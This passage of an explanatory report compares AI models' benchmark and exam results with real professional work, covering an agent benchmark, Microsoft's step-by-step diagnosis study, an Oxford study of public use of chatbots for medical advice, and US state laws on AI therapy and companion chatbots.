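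Education was the weakest field. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 averaged less than 25 out of 100 there, compared with 50 to 55 in business and law and more than 55 in computational mathematics. Models have scored above 90% on teacher exams, but those high scores didn't bring success on the paperwork of the same profession. The evidence is too thin to conclude that models know about teaching but can't do it, because the public tasks average about 12 per field and the education tasks are done on a computer, with no class of pupils.

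Sun and colleagues also sorted the failures of one agent, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code. They attribute about three quarters to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, and conclude that the main bottleneck is domain knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a plan. The agents tended to write an improvised script where a practitioner would use the trade's usual software. Textbooks and exams rarely cover which program an architect would use to turn a drawing into a 3D model, or what the next person to work on the file needs from it. People learn this at work, so it could well be knowledge that the missing traineeship would have supplied.

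But agents' lack of practice with graphical software explains some of it. About a third of the public tasks list graphical software as the main tool, and agents seldom used it, perhaps because their developers had trained them mostly on code. Developers can close that gap. The reference answer is also one expert's finished project, so another expert with a different but defensible method might miss full marks too.

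These results are half a year old. On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many projects as the strongest models released just before it, so the best agents of December 2026 would probably score above 24% on Agents' Last Exam.

### Hard diagnoses, one question at a time

Like the case questions for counsellors, a medical exam question gives the findings, but a doctor has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. Medicine also has a scored test that is closer to doctors' work than an exam is.

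*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, turns 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a simulation of step-by-step diagnosis. The doctor or AI system first sees two or three sentences about a patient, for example that a young woman has a sore throat with swelling and bleeding near a tonsil and that antibiotics haven't helped. They can then ask a question, order a test or end the case by committing to a diagnosis.

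A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only what a question or test would show in a clinic. If someone orders a test that the real patient never had, the Gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case. In early trials it answered "Not Available", but people could tell from this that they were on the wrong track. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its replies objected to eight and agreed that none gave away the diagnosis. Another model then compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as right if the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. Doctors who checked 112 of these verdicts disagreed with five, four of which they thought were too strict.

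The AI system MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests, and one checks the others for consistency.

The final study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the complex cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Microsoft announced the results under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence*.

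The lead is too large to be explained by chance or lenient marking. Because the system had to gather the facts itself, the lead is also much better evidence of diagnostic skill than a score on a licensing exam. It fits with the exam results too, since models began outscoring most doctors on exams some time ago.

The comparison still favours the model in several ways. Doctors and editors choose cases for the journal because they are baffling, and a general physician who met one would call a specialist, but Microsoft compared its system with physicians working alone, without specialists. That objection has less force for the emergency cases, where the system's lead shrank from 47 points to 33. The physicians also had to work by typing questions to a program, without seeing how ill the patient looked. This restriction did not handicap the model, which only ever works from text.

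Much of the accuracy comes from the underlying model. In the 2025 version of the study, OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% without the panel and 79.9% with it. The panel mainly reduced the estimated cost per case, from $7,850 to $2,397, which was somewhat less than the physicians spent. GPT-4o scored only 49.3% on its own, although it scored above the pass marks of the American counselling exams. A model can therefore pass exams and still fall far short when it has to find the facts itself.

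EconoTimes points out that the simulation did not establish treatment quality or patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO while doctors assess them independently, but it has not given a start date.

### What the user gets out of it

The Gatekeeper answers every question precisely and in clinical language. Real patients leave things out, often because they don't know, for example, that a stiff neck matters more than a headache. A University of Oxford study shows how damaging these omissions can be.

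In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever source they liked, such as a search engine.

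| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either measure. The models evidently had the knowledge, because they named a relevant condition nearly every time they received the full description. But participants often gave the model only some of the facts, and sometimes they settled on another condition even though the model had mentioned the right one.

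The same study is relevant to Microsoft's because Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with patients played by a model. These simulated patients did better than the people, and their results didn't predict where the people would fail. A simulation with a cooperative patient therefore probably overstates what a system would achieve in a clinic, though nobody knows by how much.

The models in the Oxford study date from 2024, and newer ones ask more follow-up questions. Better questioning would fix part of the problem.

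The answer also depends on who the user is. A doctor who consults a model can supply the relevant facts and notice a bad suggestion, but a frightened parent can do neither reliably and would get less from the same model. The trial of the Therabot counselling chatbot suggests that ordinary people can still benefit directly from a system built for one purpose and supervised by staff.

### What authorities have decided

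Lawmakers have mostly not waited for this evidence, and psychotherapy is the first profession in which many of them have limited the use of AI. Illinois, Nevada and Utah did so in 2025, according to The Professions Cloud's *State AI Therapy Laws in 2026* (2026), and Colorado, Maine and Tennessee followed in 2026. Illinois allows licensed therapists to use AI for administrative work and other support, but a system may not make therapeutic decisions by itself or conduct therapy with clients. Offenders face fines of up to $10,000.

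Counts of these laws vary. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, counts six states, leaving out Colorado and Maine and adding Utah. Utah's law regulates mental-health chatbots without banning them, which explains why only Moen includes it. Moen, who works for an app maker, includes only laws that appear on an official site, which may be why Colorado and Maine are missing.

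California nearly joined them. Its legislature passed SB 903, which its author, Senator Steve Padilla, said would let AI do administrative work and support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy (Ibarra, 2026, *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice*). The governor vetoed it but signed a related bill, AB 1979, according to The Professions Cloud.

A line like Padilla's would exclude a model even if it scored 100% on the National Counselor Examination or outdid human therapists in a large trial. One argument for this is that a licence certifies knowledge and also gives a board someone to question and suspend. The British doctors who faced sanctions could lose the right to practise, whereas a state can fine the company behind a chatbot but has no licence to take away. However, a ban has a drawback if many people's only alternative to a chatbot is no help at all. Banning a product outright also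 makes it harder to find out whether it works.

Another group of laws covers "companion" chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found four common themes: telling users they are talking to a machine, protecting minors, responding to crises, and not misrepresenting the bot as offering licensed professional services. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and nine more take effect in 2027. States will probably pass more, since legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

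The ban on misrepresentation is the most relevant to exam scores. Several models have passed the counselling exam, but stating this on a chatbot's home page would lead many users to think that the product had met all the conditions for a licence, when it has met only one.

In January 2026 Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy announced a pilot in which a system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. Renewals are a narrow job because a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the medicine. Before the system could handle a class of drugs alone, doctors had to review 250 renewals in that class, much as a supervisor would check a trainee's work. The state used these reviews, rather than an exam score, to decide how much to trust the system with each class.
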